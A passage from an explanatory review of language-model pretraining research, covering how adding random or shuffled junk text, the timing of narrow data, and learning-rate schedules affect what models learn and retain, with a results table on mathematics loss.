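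*Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on the same experiments, presents the theory as an illustration of a possible mechanism, not a proof about real language models. Direct evidence would require finding such specialised features inside a trained model and showing that later training does not change them.

### Random strings and shuffled text

Adding text with no value is a harder test of the mixture's protective effect than adding useful data such as music and chemistry. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) did this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which studies whether developers need to filter web text before pretraining.

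The researchers started with 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and added one of two kinds of junk. The first was strings of invented words, drawn at random from a list of 10,000 words of three to eight letters. The second was other web documents with their words in random order. The most extreme mix had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. They trained models of different sizes for many passes over the data and measured the average loss on three collections of normal English text.

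Models with 15 million weights had a higher loss whenever the data included junk. The gap narrowed as the models grew. At 330 million weights, models trained with added shuffled text overtook the model trained on the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens, except in the eightfold case, which had not caught up by 100 billion. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together, so a large model can learn from them. The random strings contain almost nothing to learn, but they also did little harm to the larger models. Adding 20% random strings lowered the loss, possibly by reducing overfitting.

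Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model processes the junk in parts of the network that it does not need for ordinary text. They prove a version of this for a linear model that must learn several tasks with entirely separate inputs. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the tasks in descending order, and the model has room for r of them, its lowest possible excess loss is

excess loss = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

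If three tasks have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for two of them has an excess loss of 1, and a model with room for all three has none. The proof assumes that the inputs never overlap, so it does not cover data that a model could mistake for ordinary text.

Content does matter in two cases. At the very start of a document, nothing yet shows whether the words will be shuffled. The model's predictions for the first token were no better than those of a model trained without shuffled text, and more training would probably not help because the information is missing. False statements in normal prose should also do harm if they are repeated often enough, because nothing in a sentence like "Copenhagen is the capital of France" marks it as text to ignore. Mohri and colleagues did not train on such statements, but they searched web text for documents relevant to exam questions in four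 subjects. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

### Content or timing

The junk experiment suggests that being off-distribution does not by itself make data harmful. In pretraining, off-distribution data is mixed with ordinary text, and a model with spare capacity can learn to tell the two apart. If the model were trained on the same strings alone after pretraining, they would supply the whole gradient, and there would be no ordinary text to help preserve its earlier abilities.

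However, no direct comparison establishes this. Mohri and colleagues never trained on the strings separately at the end, and the random molecules that Wilson and colleagues added after pretraining did too little damage to serve as a comparison. The molecular model was also smaller than the 15-million-weight models that junk text damaged.

Early mixing also changes both when the model sees the data and what else is in the batch, whereas replay changes only the batch. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of timing, because it paused language pretraining to train on abstract, non-language data by itself. Placing this phase before language pretraining gave the largest gains on question answering after a final fine-tune. Placing it in the middle gave smaller gains, and placing it at the end gave none on average, even at the best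 learning rate tested. The experiment measured benefit, not damage, so it only partly supports the argument that late placement makes unusual data harmful.

### Data and learning-rate schedules

The effect of timing is also hard to separate from that of the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes over 250 runs on this problem. In the main series, a model with 630 million weights was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematics. These runs differed only in when the mathematics appeared and when the learning rate fell.

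Suppose a tenth of the added tokens are mathematics and the learning rate falls linearly to 2% of its peak. If all the mathematics comes at the end, the learning rate during it averages about 7% of the peak. If the mathematics instead makes up 20% of the second half, the average is about 27%. Early mixing therefore looks better partly because the model takes larger steps on the mathematics. The table shows the lowest mathematics loss for each schedule at this 10% budget, among runs that switched once from web text to a fixed mixture.

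| Learning rate | Best share of mathematics after the switch | Mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 20% | 1.611 |
| Constant | 100% | 1.542 |
| Falls from the switch onwards | 100% | 1.539 |
| Falls over the last 40% of the time after the switch | 100% | 1.516 |

When the learning rate fell throughout training, mixing in web text improved the loss on both mathematics and web text. When the rate was constant, ending on pure mathematics gave the lowest mathematics loss but raised the loss on web text, so the developer has to choose between learning and retention. The study mostly searched for the lowest mathematics loss, so its best schedules may not be the best for someone who wants to keep old abilities.

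These results qualify the case for early mixing but don't remove it. The specialised-pretraining and early-exposure experiments both included a search over fine-tuning learning rates, so a badly chosen rate is less likely to explain their gains. The specialised-pretraining models were also trained on the narrow data over 200 billion tokens, compared with 21 billion here. But Feng and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a curve in the second stage, and neither group varied the shape of the pretraining schedule together with the placement of the data.

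### Who can use early mixing

A hospital or law firm that downloads a model cannot add its own data to the model's pretraining, and it may be unable to give private records to the developer. The company behind specialised pretraining argues that more organisations should pretrain small models of their own. It estimates that pretraining a model with a billion weights costs more than fine-tuning one three times the size, but that the smaller model is cheaper to run and makes up the difference after about a trillion tokens of use. Few organisations with one specialised dataset will process that much text, and the company has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

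The method would not suit very small datasets anyway. The hundred BACE molecules would have to be repeated 80,000 times to make up 0.1% of the 8 billion molecules SELFIES-TED is said to have trained on, and the music experiments suggest that the model would memorise them long before that. Fifty repetitions would add only 5,000 examples to those billions, which may be too few to have any lasting effect.

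An outsider with general text and enough computing power can still imitate the later form of the method by continuing pretraining for a long run with 1% narrow data. This is replay with 99% old data, and it worked better than mixing from the start for the 30-million-token music set. An outsider can also compare several downloadable models on the narrow dataset before choosing one. The OLMo-2-7B result suggests that a model will retain material better through later fine-tuning if the base model already predicts it well, although nobody has tested this as a way of choosing a model.
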